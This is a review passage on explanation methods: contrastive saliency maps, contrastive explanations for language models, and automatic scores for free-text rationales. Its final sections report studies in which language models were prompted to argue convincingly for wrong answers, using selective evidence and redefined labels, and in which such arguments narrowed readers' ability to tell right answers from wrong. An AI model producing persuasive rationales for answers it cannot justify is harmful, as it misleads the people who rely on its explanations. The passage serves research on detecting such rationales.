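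Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, turned the comparison into a statistical test. For each picture, they made one map for the classifier's first choice and another for its second choice. They kept the highest-scoring 5% of pixels in each map and computed

> overlap = pixels that appear in both sets ÷ pixels in one set

An overlap of 1 means the two maps pick out the same pixels. Williamson and colleagues tested whether the median overlap across many pictures was below 0.5. They used only pictures that the classifier got right, so the comparison was always between the right class and its strongest rival.

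They ran the test on four convolutional networks, sampling 1,000 validation images for each combination of network and dataset. They tested five existing methods and their own, CASE. The results below are for the networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. "Yes" means that the median overlap was significantly below half.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
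| Grad-CAM | no | yes | no | no |
| AblationCAM | no | yes | no | no |
| LayerCAM | yes | yes | no | no |
| Grad-CAM++ | yes | yes | no | yes |
| ScoreCAM | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CASE | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The existing methods passed in 10 of 20 cases, and Grad-CAM passed on only one network. This is a poor record for an easy test. Two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by about 5%, and a method can pass with several times that much overlap. Some overlap is reasonable, though, because the classifier's second choice is often closely related to its first, and a network may need to use the same part of a shark to decide between two species. The authors expect maps for "airplane" and "barbell" to differ more than maps for "terrier" and "poodle".

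DenseNet had no failures when its maps came from the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class. When the maps came from the normalisation layer that follows, almost all the channels were active, and only ScoreCAM and CASE still passed. The same network and method can therefore pass or fail depending on the layer. Retraining DenseNet from five different random starting points made little difference.

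A low overlap isn't enough to make a map good, because a method that highlighted random pixels would easily pass this test. ScoreCAM may have passed on ResNet for a similar reason, even though the paper's example pictures for that network include ScoreCAM maps that look identical or are missing. A researcher therefore also has to check that the highlighted pixels matter to the classifier.

### Subtracting what two classes share

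CASE tries to remove the evidence that a class shares with its rivals. It first finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the chosen one and averages their gradients. It then removes the part of the chosen class's gradient that points in the same direction as this average. If g is the chosen class's gradient and r is the average for the rivals, what remains is

> g − (g · r ÷ r · r) × r

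Suppose a network has only two channels, one that detects the outline of a dog and one that detects blue eyes. The gradients for "husky" are 3 and 1, and the gradients for its one rival, "malamute", are 2.8 and 0. An ordinary map gives most weight to the outline for both breeds. The formula leaves 0 for the outline and 1 for the eyes, so the new husky map highlights only the eyes. (These numbers are invented.)

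To check that the highlighted pixels mattered, Williamson and colleagues removed them and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. On ResNet it fell by 14.1 percentage points with CASE and by 13.4 to 14.1 points with the other methods, which is no real difference. On VGG, CASE's 13.2 points were significantly fewer than LayerCAM's 15.4 and ScoreCAM's 14.7. (The text of the paper also counts Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on VGG, but the paper's own figures give it a smaller drop, of 10.2 points.)

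CASE therefore gained class sensitivity without losing much on this second measure, except on VGG. The paper suggests that the pixels that best separate two classes need not be the ones that contribute most to the classifier's confidence. An ordinary map may be better for learning what the network relies on overall, and a contrastive one for learning why it classified an image as a husky rather than a malamute. The experiments cover only convolutional image classifiers, so they don't show how well the idea works for the transformer networks behind today's language models.

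### One word rather than another

A language model chooses each token, or piece of text, from tens of thousands of possibilities, so ordinary highlighting of the input words that influenced its choice is rather uninformative. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which the model GPT-2 continues with "barking". A standard method puts most of the weight on "from", which matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". But "from" would matter just as much if the next word were "crying" or "walking".

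Yin and Neubig's solution is to explain the difference between two scores. If q(barking) and q(crying) are the model's scores for the two words, they compute the gradient of

> q(barking) − q(crying)

with respect to each word in the input. An input word gets a high value if it pushes the two scores apart. With "crying" as the foil, the method highlights "dog". With "walking" as the foil it highlights "stop", presumably because people ask others to stop unwelcome things.

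Another version of the method erases one input word at a time. In an invented example, erasing "from" lowers the scores for "barking" and "crying" by 5 points each, while erasing "dog" lowers "barking" by 3 points and raises "crying" by 1. An ordinary explanation of "barking" ranks "from" first, with 5 points against 3 for "dog". A contrastive explanation subtracts the effect on "crying", which gives "from" a value of 0 and "dog" a value of 4. Contrastive decoding uses a similar subtraction to steer what a model writes.

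Yin and Neubig describe an earlier method for text classifiers that also combined erasure with a contrast. It erased a feature of the input, kept only the part of the model's internal representation that separated two classes, and compared the probabilities of those classes before and after. Yin and Neubig wanted a method that could handle long inputs and a whole vocabulary of possible foils.

They first tested whether their explanations identified the right evidence in sentences where grammar determines the correct word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" makes "themselves" correct and "herself" wrong. Contrastive explanations generally identified such words better than ordinary explanations, which did not always do better than random scores.

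They then asked ten graduate students in machine learning to predict which of two possible next words GPT-2 had preferred. The students saw the beginning of each sentence and, in most conditions, an explanation. GPT-2 was right in half of the examples, so the students couldn't do well just by picking the correct word. The students made 4,000 judgements in all.

| Explanation shown | Correct predictions | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Students called it useful |
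| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient, ordinary | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive versions significantly improved the students' predictions, but only by about 1.5 percentage points for each method. With 800 judgements per condition, that is 12 or 13 more correct predictions. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, the students did little better than chance, whatever they saw.

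The largest effect was that the students called the contrastive erasure explanations useful 18 percentage points more often than the ordinary ones. Their accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, so a study that had asked people only whether the explanations helped would have greatly exaggerated the benefit.

Yin and Neubig also used the contrasts to study what evidence GPT-2 relied on for whole groups of words. They took "he" as the model's choice, tried thousands of foils, and found that the female pronouns formed a group for which GPT-2 drew on similar parts of the context. Names in the text often decided the pronoun's gender. When the model picked the wrong pronoun, a gender-neutral name or pronouns of the opposite gender elsewhere in the passage had often influenced it. Contrastive explanation is useful here because it can show an engineer why the model made a particular kind of mistake.

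These experiments used an older model, GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters and wrote its next word without any reasoning trace. A current model may write thousands of words before it answers, and contrasting "neither" with "metal" at the end would probably pick out whichever line of the trace had already stated the conclusion. The gradient version also requires access to the model's internals. Ordinary users of a commercial chatbot don't have that access, so any contrastive explanation they get is one the model writes.

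### Asking for the contrast in words

Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021), in *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, had language models complete sentences that compared two candidate answers, such as that peanuts are usually salty while raisins are sweet. The model then used the completed sentence when choosing its answer, which improved its results on two sets of commonsense questions over earlier explanations that made no comparison.

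A researcher can also test whether the model used a written contrast like this one by swapping fact and foil, so that the raisins become salty and the peanuts sweet. If the model changes its answer, it was using the comparison, and if it doesn't, the comparison probably had little to do with the choice. This is evidence only about faithfulness, so a model that follows a false comparison to a wrong answer still passes.

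Later work cast doubt on how much the contrast adds. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) had people mark the words in short biographies that explained either an occupation label, such as "nurse", or why the label was "nurse" rather than "physician". People marked largely the same words in both cases. Heat maps from three families of language models also changed little with the contrast, and matched the human choices equally well with or without it.

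The paper concludes that people don't necessarily explain things contrastively. Someone who agrees with Miller could instead argue that annotators already have "physician" in mind when they explain "nurse", so naming it doesn't change which words they mark. Either way, asking for a contrast may produce much the same evidence as asking for an ordinary explanation, at least when the researcher names the obvious alternative.

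The choice of rival answer may matter more when readers are likely to make a particular mistake. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) designed explanations around the answer a person was likely to give. For the spoon question, that would mean explaining why "neither" is right rather than "metal", since few people are tempted by "wood". Their result is about how well people learn to decide for themselves, not whether they can spot an AI system's wrong answers.

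### Refuting the rival is also persuasive

*Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (Elaraby, Litman and colleagues, 2024) examines what makes a rationale convincing. The researchers gave nine language models pairs of arguments on the same side of a controversial topic, such as whether flu vaccination should be mandatory. Each model had to pick the better argument and give its reasons. The researchers kept only the pairs on which every model picked the argument that human annotators preferred. All the rationales for a given pair therefore defended the same choice and differed only in how persuasive they were.

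Crowdworkers compared rationales two at a time and said which was more persuasive. They also judged whether each rationale refuted the argument that the model had rejected and whether it added anything new. Refutation influenced persuasiveness more than novelty or length did. When the researchers compared only rationales of similar length, refutation was still more common among the persuasive ones, but novelty no longer made a significant difference.

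They also tried to improve the weakly persuasive rationales of a small model, Llama2-7B-chat. When they told it to write two sentences supporting its chosen argument and two against the other, its average rank for persuasiveness rose from 4.31 to 6.65, where 9 was the best. When they instead had it assess its own rationale and rewrite it if necessary, the rank rose only to 5.15. GPT-4 judged this comparison, and its earlier judgments had roughly matched those of the crowdworkers. The extra sentences may account for some of the gain, because longer rationales were also more persuasive.

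The instruction made the case for the same choice more convincing without giving a better reason to think the choice was right. Across models, persuasiveness also did not correlate significantly with how often a model picked the argument the annotators preferred. This result is weak evidence because it compares only a handful of models and because the task has no right answers beyond the annotators' preferences. But nothing in the experiment suggests that the models refuted the rival argument only when they had good grounds to.

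Nor does a contrast require good grounds. A model defending "metal" could recast the earlier invented fact as a contrast:

> The metal spoon is colder, rather than the two being the same temperature. Wood stops cooling when it reaches room temperature, but metal conducts heat so well that it keeps losing heat.

An explanation of this kind names the strongest rival answer and gives a difference that would decide between the two. Lipton's rule requires that difference to exist, but a language model can describe one that doesn't. A model defending a wrong answer can argue against the right one in the same way. The contrast gives the reader a specific claim to check, but a reader who can't check it might only find the rationale more convincing.

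## Scoring whether a written rationale fits only its own answer

Datasets of rationales can contain hundreds of thousands of examples, too many for people to check, so researchers have built automatic measures in which a second model reads the rationales instead. The measures differ mainly in how they handle label leakage, because a rationale that gives away its answer can easily look like one that supports it.

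### Predicting the answer with and without the rationale

A model is *simulatable* to the extent that an observer can predict its answers. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used this idea to score written rationales. Their observer, or simulator, was T5-Base, a small language model that they trained for the job. It predicted another model's answer twice, first from the question alone and then from the question and the rationale together. The rationale gets credit for the improvement:

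> gain = accuracy with the question and rationale − accuracy with the question alone

The simulator has to predict the model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. A rationale for "metal" therefore scores well if it helps the simulator predict that the model answered "metal".

This improved on the usual practice of the time, which was to count the phrases that a model's explanation shared with a human one. Hase and colleagues point out that if the correct answer is A and the model answers B, the count goes up when the model explains A instead of B.

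But a model can get a high gain just by restating its answer. After reading one model's explanations for a set of sentence pairs, the simulator predicted that model's answers 99.97% of the time, which is very weak evidence that the explanations contained any reasons.

Rationales written by people usually leak the answer too. Hase and colleagues estimate that the answer is revealed by about 85% of the human rationales in CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% of those in e-SNLI, the dataset with the race dog. They don't consider a leak a fault in itself, since a good reason often points clearly to its answer.

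*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* reports that readers who saw only the rationale, without the question, could pick the right answer for 43% of a sample from CoS-E and 78% of a sample from ECQA, a later and more careful set of rationales for the same kind of question. Yet ECQA's rationales were better in a direct comparison, where 85.8% of them added useful background knowledge, against 30.0% for CoS-E.

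One of the paper's authors also sorted 1,221 CoS-E rationales by hand. About 45% gave the answer away and added nothing, such as "discount shop retail shop" to explain why a cheap book will be found in a discount store. Another 7% gave the answer away but added something useful. For example, a rationale saying that Mexico is one of the largest coffee producers reveals the answer "Mexico" but also gives a reason to expect good coffee there. A measure that penalised every rationale for giving the answer away would penalise these useful ones too.

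Asking people to rate the rationales doesn't solve the problem. Hase and colleagues had crowdworkers score explanations from 1 to 5, and the best predictor of a high score was whether the simulator could guess the answer from the explanation alone. Explanations that leaked the answer in this way scored slightly higher than those that didn't, at 2.58 against 2.44 for commonsense questions.

### LAS and RQ

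Hase and colleagues' solution was *leakage-adjusted simulatability*, or LAS. The simulator makes a third prediction, from the rationale without the question. If this prediction matches the model's answer, the rationale counts as leaking. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) quotes a strange example from earlier work, "A woman is not a person". The answer would be hard to guess from this rationale alone, because it could support either "contradiction" or "entailment" depending on the sentences it comes with.

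The researcher then computes the gain separately for each group and takes the plain average:

> LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking rationales + gain for non-leaking rationales)

Suppose 90 of 100 rationales leak. The simulator gets 60 of those 90 answers right without the rationales and all 90 with them, a gain of 33 percentage points. For the ten non-leaking rationales, it gets six answers right without them and five with them, a loss of 10 points. The ordinary gain over all 100 is 29 points, but LAS is only about 12 because it gives the two groups equal weight.

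(These numbers are invented.) They also show two weaknesses of LAS. The final score depends heavily on a few non-leaking examples, and it is undefined if every rationale leaks, because there is no second group to average. Leaked answers also still contribute to the gain in the first group, so averaging reduces their effect but doesn't remove it.

The simulator also sorts the rationales imperfectly. Three of the researchers did its task themselves on 600 examples, and they could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 rationales it had classed as non-leaking.

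Wiegreffe and colleagues use a variant that later papers call RQ, for rationale quality. It has the same form as the simulatability gain, but the simulator predicts the correct answer instead of the model's. They made this change because their experiments added noise to the model's input, and under heavy noise its answers became too garbled to predict.

With this change, a persuasive rationale for a wrong answer can mislead the simulator and lower the score. On the newer version of CoS-E, human rationales raised the simulator's accuracy by 19.1 percentage points, while rationales from a model that answered and explained together lowered it by 6.1. Some of that loss presumably came from rationales for wrong answers.

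However, RQ does not correct for leakage. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and its rationales only restate its answers. A simulator that is right 60% of the time without the rationales could copy those answers and gain 10 points. RQ would then reflect the model's accuracy, even though the rationales gave no reasons.

### Should the bare answer get the top score?

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, take the opposite view of leakage. They regard these measures as tests of how consistent a rationale is with its answer. A good measure should therefore give the bare answer the highest score, since nothing is more consistent with an answer than itself. They also want that score to stay the same whether the model was right or wrong.

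Existing measures failed the paper's checks, which the paper attributes to the simulators' pretraining. A simulator that already knows a lot about the world may predict the answer without needing the rationale, or may disagree with the rationale because of what it knows. Using simulators without pretraining improved results on the bare-answer check by an average of 41.7%.

This is a sensible way to calibrate a measure of consistency, since researchers rarely know what score an ordinary rationale should get. But consistency is only a minimum requirement, and Chan and colleagues say that it gives a narrow view of faithfulness and plausibility. If the bare answer gets the top score, then "the metal spoon is colder" scores higher than every argument about the spoons, including the sound one.

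### REV: subtracting what a vacuous rationale gives

In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) try to measure what a rationale adds beyond the question and the answer. They compare it with a *vacuous rationale*, which joins the question and answer into one sentence, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

REV needs two evaluators, which are language models trained on human rationales for correct answers. One, g′, reads only the vacuous sentence b. The other, g, reads b together with the rationale r. Each gives a probability that the answer is y, and the score is

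> REV(x, y, r) = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

The vacuous sentence contains the answer but doesn't mark which word it is, so the first probability can be well below 1, and the rationale can raise it. A positive score means the rationale made the answer more likely, zero means it made no difference, and a negative score means it made the answer less likely.

Here is how this might work for the two spoons, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

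| Answer | Rationale | Probability from the vacuous sentence | Probability with the rationale added | REV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | Both spoons have reached room temperature | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Neither | Neither spoon is colder | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Metal | Both spoons have reached room temperature | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 |
| Metal | Metal keeps cooling until it is below the temperature of the air | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.43 |

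REV deals well with the second row (a restated answer) and the third (a rationale attached to the wrong answer). But the invented fact for "metal" scores slightly higher than the sound argument for "neither". The formula allows this because y is the answer the rationale is meant to support, whether or not that answer is correct. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV can be positive for a wrong answer, and recommend reporting it alongside accuracy.

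One of their real examples asks what is likely to happen to someone who does housework all day. The correct option was "get tired", but when the researchers added noise to the input, the model chose "backache" instead. Its rationale began "Backache is a condition of being tired" and then said that a day of housework is likely to make people tired. This rationale got a REV of 1.29, almost as high as the 1.36 for the model's rationale for "get tired". It seems to support "get tired" at least as well as "backache", so it would probably fail the answer-swap test. REV doesn't measure this because it doesn't score the same text paired with "get tired".

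Chen and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale when they scored reasoning traces from two older models, GPT-3 and LaMDA. GPT-3 answered 77% of the commonsense questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but their average REV scores were close, at 0.92 and 0.99. For each model, the scores for right and wrong answers also had similar distributions, so knowing a trace's REV score would have helped little in judging whether its answer was right.

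REV did distinguish relevant rationales from irrelevant ones on average. Human rationales averaged 1.14, while sentences from a knowledge base that mentioned the correct answer without explaining it averaged 0.26. But individual scores can be much closer. "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43 as a reason for putting a car in the driveway, while the human rationale scored 0.48.

### RORA: making the leaking words useless

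REV has more serious trouble when every question has the same possible answers, such as true and false. The vacuous sentence "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" already shows that the answer is "true", so a good argument has almost nothing left to add. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, compare the rationale with the question alone instead, and try to stop the evaluator from using any words that leak the answer. They do this in three steps:

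1. A very simple model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. The researchers trace its predictions back to individual words and mark the words that influence them most. They choose a simple model because it can't follow an argument and has to rely on giveaways.
2. Another model rewrites the marked words once for each possible answer. "The answer is True" may become "The answer is False", but the example keeps its original label, so the rewritten words stop being a reliable clue.
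3. The evaluator trains on all the versions together. A penalty discourages it from relying on anything that predicts the answer in one version but not in another.

RORA is then the average of

> log p(answer | question, rationale) − log p(answer | question)

on the original rationales, with the specially trained evaluator supplying the first probability and an ordinary one the second.

Simply deleting the marked words would leave clues. In English, "not" usually follows an auxiliary verb, so a blank in that position suggests a negation.

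Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. For the question about Chuck Norris, the human rationale says that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. The bare leak says only "The answer is True". The scales differ, so the numbers in this table are comparable only within a column:

| Rationale | RQ | LAS | REV | RORA |
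| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 0.138 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Human plus bare leak | 0.406 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Vacuous | 0.376 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Bare leak | 0.406 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

REV scores the bare leak (0.147) well above the human rationale (−0.038). RORA reverses the order, scoring the leak 0.038 and the human rationale 0.115, and adding a leak to the human rationale hardly changes its RORA score. The three steps are responsible for this. Without them, the human rationale scored 0.121 and the leak 0.673, close to the maximum of 0.693 (ln 2) for a choice between two equally likely answers.

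RORA doesn't remove the leak completely, since the bare leak still scores a third as high as the human rationale. The gap was much wider with a larger evaluator, where the human rationale scored 0.381 and the bare leak scored 0.024.

REV also did much better on ECQA, where each question has its own set of options. It scored the human rationales at 0.284 and the bare leaks at −0.010. REV's failure on StrategyQA therefore doesn't extend to every dataset, but true-or-false questions are too common to treat as a special case.

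RORA also agreed better than REV with human ratings of individual rationales, though its correlation with them was still modest (0.36, against 0.05 for REV). The method requires some tuning, because if the penalty in the third step is too strong, the evaluator ignores nearly everything and all the scores fall towards zero.

### Supporting an answer is easier than showing it is right

Even a perfect version of RORA would score only how well a rationale supports the answer paired with it. In the StrategyQA experiments, that answer was always the one the dataset gave as correct. If the label were "metal", the formula would allow an invented fact to get a high score. Jiang and colleagues say their measure does not address whether a rationale is true.

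The human ratings don't fill this gap. Raters in both the REV and RORA studies were told that the answer might be wrong and that they should ignore this. They judged whether the explanation justified the given answer and how much information it added. Agreement with these raters is evidence that a measure detects support for the given answer, but not that it helps anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

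These measures come close to the answer-swap test. An evaluator that spreads its probability over a fixed set of answers can't give a high probability to all of them, so a rationale that fits a rival answer equally well will usually score badly. A researcher could run a close version of the full test by keeping the rationale fixed and recording the evaluator's probability for every rival. With REV, the researcher would also have to remove the vacuous sentence, which names the original answer, or change it to match each rival.

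The rival-rationale test needs a real argument for each answer. RORA's rewritten rationales don't meet this requirement, because RORA changes only the words that leak the answer and uses the rewrites to train its evaluator.

Hase and colleagues came closer with one of the explanation methods they tested. A model wrote an explanation for every possible answer, and a classifier then chose among the answers using those explanations. The explanations got LAS scores close to those of human explanations, but the classifier was not significantly more accurate than a model given no explanations. These were small models from 2020, and the classifier may have been too weak to use a good argument. Still, the experiment shows that explanations can get a high LAS score without measurably helping a model choose between answers.

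A score for support can also penalise a model for refusing to defend an answer, which is useful behaviour when the answer is wrong. One StrategyQA question asks whether the Great Wall of China could connect two American baseball teams, the Dodgers and the White Sox. The dataset's answer is "true", presumably because the wall is long enough. Asked to justify this, GPT-3.5 replied that it could give no rationale because the answer was not accurate. It had misunderstood the question, and its reply doesn't support the answer. But an explainer that reliably refused to defend wrong answers would do extremely well on the rival-rationale test.

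These scores also do not measure how much a rationale depends on its writer having known the answer in advance. Researchers need separate measures of anchoring for that.

### Writing a rationale for one option only

Another approach is to require specific rationales from the start. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2023) introduces RULE, a dataset built from multiple-choice questions for graduate admission exams. For each of the four options, a crowdworker wrote one sentence explaining why it was right or wrong. The sentence had to apply to that option alone and be necessary for judging it.

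A second worker then saw the question, the four options and one rationale, and had to pick the option it belonged to. This is essentially an answer-swap test with a human judge. Of 4,800 rationales, 3,828 passed. About a fifth failed, even though the writers had qualified for the task and been told to be specific.

The researchers turned the surviving rationales into 3,003 new questions. Each one asks why a particular option is right or wrong, and its answer choices are the rationales for all four options. If an option accuses an argument of confusing probability with certainty, the new question might ask what shows that the argument doesn't make this mistake. All the choices are about the same passage, so a model can't answer correctly just by picking a sensible remark about it.

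| | Why the right option is right | Why a wrong option is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 93.0% | 78.9% |
| Best model without training examples from RULE | 90.0% | 59.1% |

Models were nearly as good as people at recognising the reason for the right option, but about 20 points worse at recognising the reasons against the wrong ones. The two model figures come from different models.

The wording might explain part of this, since questions about wrong options contain more negatives. Kawabata and Sugawara therefore dropped the new questions and had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, match an option to its rationale. It succeeded for 89.7% of right options and 31.5% of wrong ones, compared with 25% for guessing, so negative wording is unlikely to be the main cause.

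Giving InstructGPT the rationales didn't always help either. Its accuracy on the original questions was 72.2% without rationales, 91.4% with the rationale for the right option, and 66.0% with the rationales against the wrong options. Someone who understood why three of the four options were wrong should find the right one more easily.

These results suggest that a correct answer and a good reason for it don't prove that a model has considered the alternatives. But every model in the study dates from 2023 or earlier, and current models may do far better. RULE also doesn't test whether an argument for a wrong option would be as convincing as the one for the right option, because its rationales for the wrong options all argue against them.

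### Newer checks

Two recent studies score rationales with direct questions instead of comparing a simulator's predictions. In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) borrow the marking rubric from education. An evaluator answers a series of yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the explanation states a decision and gives a reason for it. If it does both, the evaluator checks six qualities, including grammar, coherence and conciseness. If the explanation also offers evidence, that evidence must be plausible.

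The researchers collected about 26,000 explanations from people and six language models. When the models' explanations were poor, it was mainly because they were not concise. The rubric works across very different tasks, but it has no question about rival answers, so a short, coherent explanation with plausible evidence could pass whichever answer it supported.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that act as judges, choosing the better of two answers and briefly explaining the choice. In its main dataset, one answer is correct and the other contains a planted error, such as a made-up fact or a missing but important qualification. Because the researchers know what the error is, they can check the judge's explanation against it.

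Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks each rationale. It accepts a rationale that identifies the relevant error or standard of comparison, and rejects one that merely restates the verdict. This is somewhat looser than requiring the judge to name the actual error, because a judge might get credit for saying that factual accuracy decided the matter. It still guards against vacuous rationales much better than a general quality rating does.

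Li and colleagues check a rationale only when the model's verdict is correct. On 245 difficult items, 75.0% of GPT-4o-mini's checked rationales were accepted, but its verdicts were usually wrong, so it gave a correct verdict with an acceptable rationale on only 20.3% of the items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 76.9%.

The acceptance rates are imprecise. GPT-4o-mini's 95% interval runs from 25% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with a human annotator on 91.7% of a separate sample of 120 rationales, and whenever they disagreed, the model had rejected a rationale that the human accepted. That is encouraging, but there was only one annotator, who could see the model's decisions.

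Other recent work still uses older ideas. Zhu and colleagues' 2026 measure, balanced verifiability, averages over groups much as LAS does, but it also tests whether raters can recognise wrong answers. It is less clear how many researchers in 2025 and 2026 still use LAS, RQ, REV or RORA themselves.

Li and colleagues' check could also cover wrong verdicts. A judge that picks the flawed answer may still give a detailed reason, perhaps by citing an error that the correct answer doesn't contain. Comparing these false claims of error with accurate ones would show whether a reader could tell them apart.

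## How people and AI judges respond to reasons for wrong answers

Researchers measure how often rationales mislead judges by showing them wrong answers with and without reasons and comparing the responses. They need to do the same with right answers, because reasons may make judges more likely to accept any answer.

### Arguing for the second-best answer

An early experiment tested explanations only for wrong answers. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) took 500 commonsense questions from ECQA and picked a "second-best" option for each, one they considered only slightly worse than the correct answer. They told language models to convince an audience that this option was definitely correct, to write a sentence against each of the other options, and not to admit that any of those others was possible.

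One question is about what the government sometimes has too much of, and the options include "control" and "trouble". GPT-3.5's argument for "trouble" was that governments face many conflicts and challenges that get in the way of good decisions.

Crowdworkers rated how convincing the second-best answer was on a scale of 1, 3 or 5, both before and after they read the explanation. They also rated whether the explanation was factually correct.

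| Model that wrote the explanation | Rating of the answer before | Rating after | Factual correctness of the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | 4.68 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | 3.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.74 | 3.84 | 4.04 |

All three increases are statistically significant, but only GPT-4's is large, and it is hard to interpret. The "before" ratings shouldn't depend on which model wrote the explanation, since the raters hadn't read it yet, but the answers GPT-4 defended started about 0.7 points lower than the others. This is most likely because different crowdworkers used the scale differently, and the paper reports poor agreement between them. Even after the explanations, GPT-4's answers had the lowest rating of the three, so its increase may be larger because the ratings had more room to rise, not because its arguments were better.

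The same crowdworkers gave both ratings, and some may have raised the second because they thought they were expected to. Because nobody read explanations for the right answers, the experiment can't show whether GPT-4's explanations would have raised the ratings of those answers by more than 0.57.

Readers gave GPT-4's explanations high marks for factual correctness, even though every one defended a wrong answer. Some explanations may have contained errors that the readers missed, but many probably resembled the first case for "metal", in which nearly every statement about the spoons was true.

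Ajwani and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo check the explanations for ten persuasion techniques. In explanations for commonsense questions, it found selective use of evidence in 67 to 79%, depending on the explainer, and favourable comparison with the other options in 79 to 90%, though the explainers' prompt had asked for that comparison. The authors expect explanations of right answers to use the same techniques, so finding these techniques wouldn't tell a reader that an answer was wrong.

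Three AI judges rated the answers too, but their scores are of little use. Each judge's average rating was the same to two decimal places whichever model had written the explanations. Either the judges were not responding to the text or the published table contains a mistake.

### Some wrong answers are hard to defend

The second half of the same study is evidence that a language model cannot justify every answer. It used sentence pairs labelled "entailment" (the first sentence establishes the second), "contradiction" (the first rules out the second) or "neutral" (neither). Ajwani and colleagues found it "almost impossible", for people or models, to argue logically that an entailment was a contradiction or the reverse, so they asked only for arguments that such pairs were neutral.

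In one pair, the first sentence describes two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water. The second says that two boys are throwing pebbles into a body of water. To justify the label "neutral", GPT-4 wrote that the second sentence was an accurate but incomplete summary of the first. This argument changes the meaning of "neutral", so anyone who knew the definition could reject it immediately. GPT-4 Turbo found this kind of reframing in at least 92% of the explanations for sentence pairs.

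The study also excluded commonsense questions where defending the wrong answer would have meant contradicting the given facts. Its results therefore apply to wrong answers that were already somewhat plausible.

### Right and wrong answers get closer together

Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2025), in *Everything is Plausible*, took 50 questions from SIQA, which is about social situations, and 50 from CQA, which is about general common sense. For each question they used the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote a short argument for each answer and another against it.

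One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the dataset's answer is "bedroom". The argument for this answer is that a bedroom is private and quiet, and the argument against it is that the bedroom is a communal space in many households.

People rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. This produced 3,000 new ratings. Ratings without any argument came from the researchers' earlier study of the same questions. The averages below for "none" are derived from the changes the paper reports.

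| Arguments shown | SIQA, right answer | SIQA, wrong answer | Gap | CQA, right answer | CQA, wrong answer | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Without arguments, people relied on their own common sense and rated the right answers almost two points higher than the wrong ones. When they read an argument by GPT-4o for each answer, the gap shrank to about one point.

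The gap between right and wrong answers narrowed partly because arguments in favour lowered people's ratings of the right ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing that an answer is plausible may make it seem less likely to people who already thought it very likely. When 17 language models rated the same answers, arguments in favour raised their ratings of right answers a little and of wrong answers much more, so their gap shrank too. For the eight OpenAI models, it fell from 1.72 to 1.11 on SIQA and from 2.06 to 1.28 on CQA. For the nine other models, it fell from 1.07 to 0.68 on SIQA and from 1.24 to 0.63 on CQA.

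Showing both the argument for an answer and the argument against it didn't restore the gap. People's ratings of right answers fell by 0.75 on SIQA and 0.65 on CQA, while their ratings of wrong answers hardly moved. The argument against generally had more influence. But both arguments were about the same answer, so nobody read an argument for one answer alongside an argument for its rival.

The table also allows a comparison that the paper doesn't make, between the right answer shown with only an argument against it and the wrong answer shown with only an argument for it. People rate the wrong answer slightly higher on SIQA, at 2.81 against 2.72, but still favour the right answer on CQA. Both groups of models favour the wrong answer on both datasets, by 0.7 to 0.9 points. The choice of which arguments to show can therefore affect these models' ratings more than whether the answer is right.

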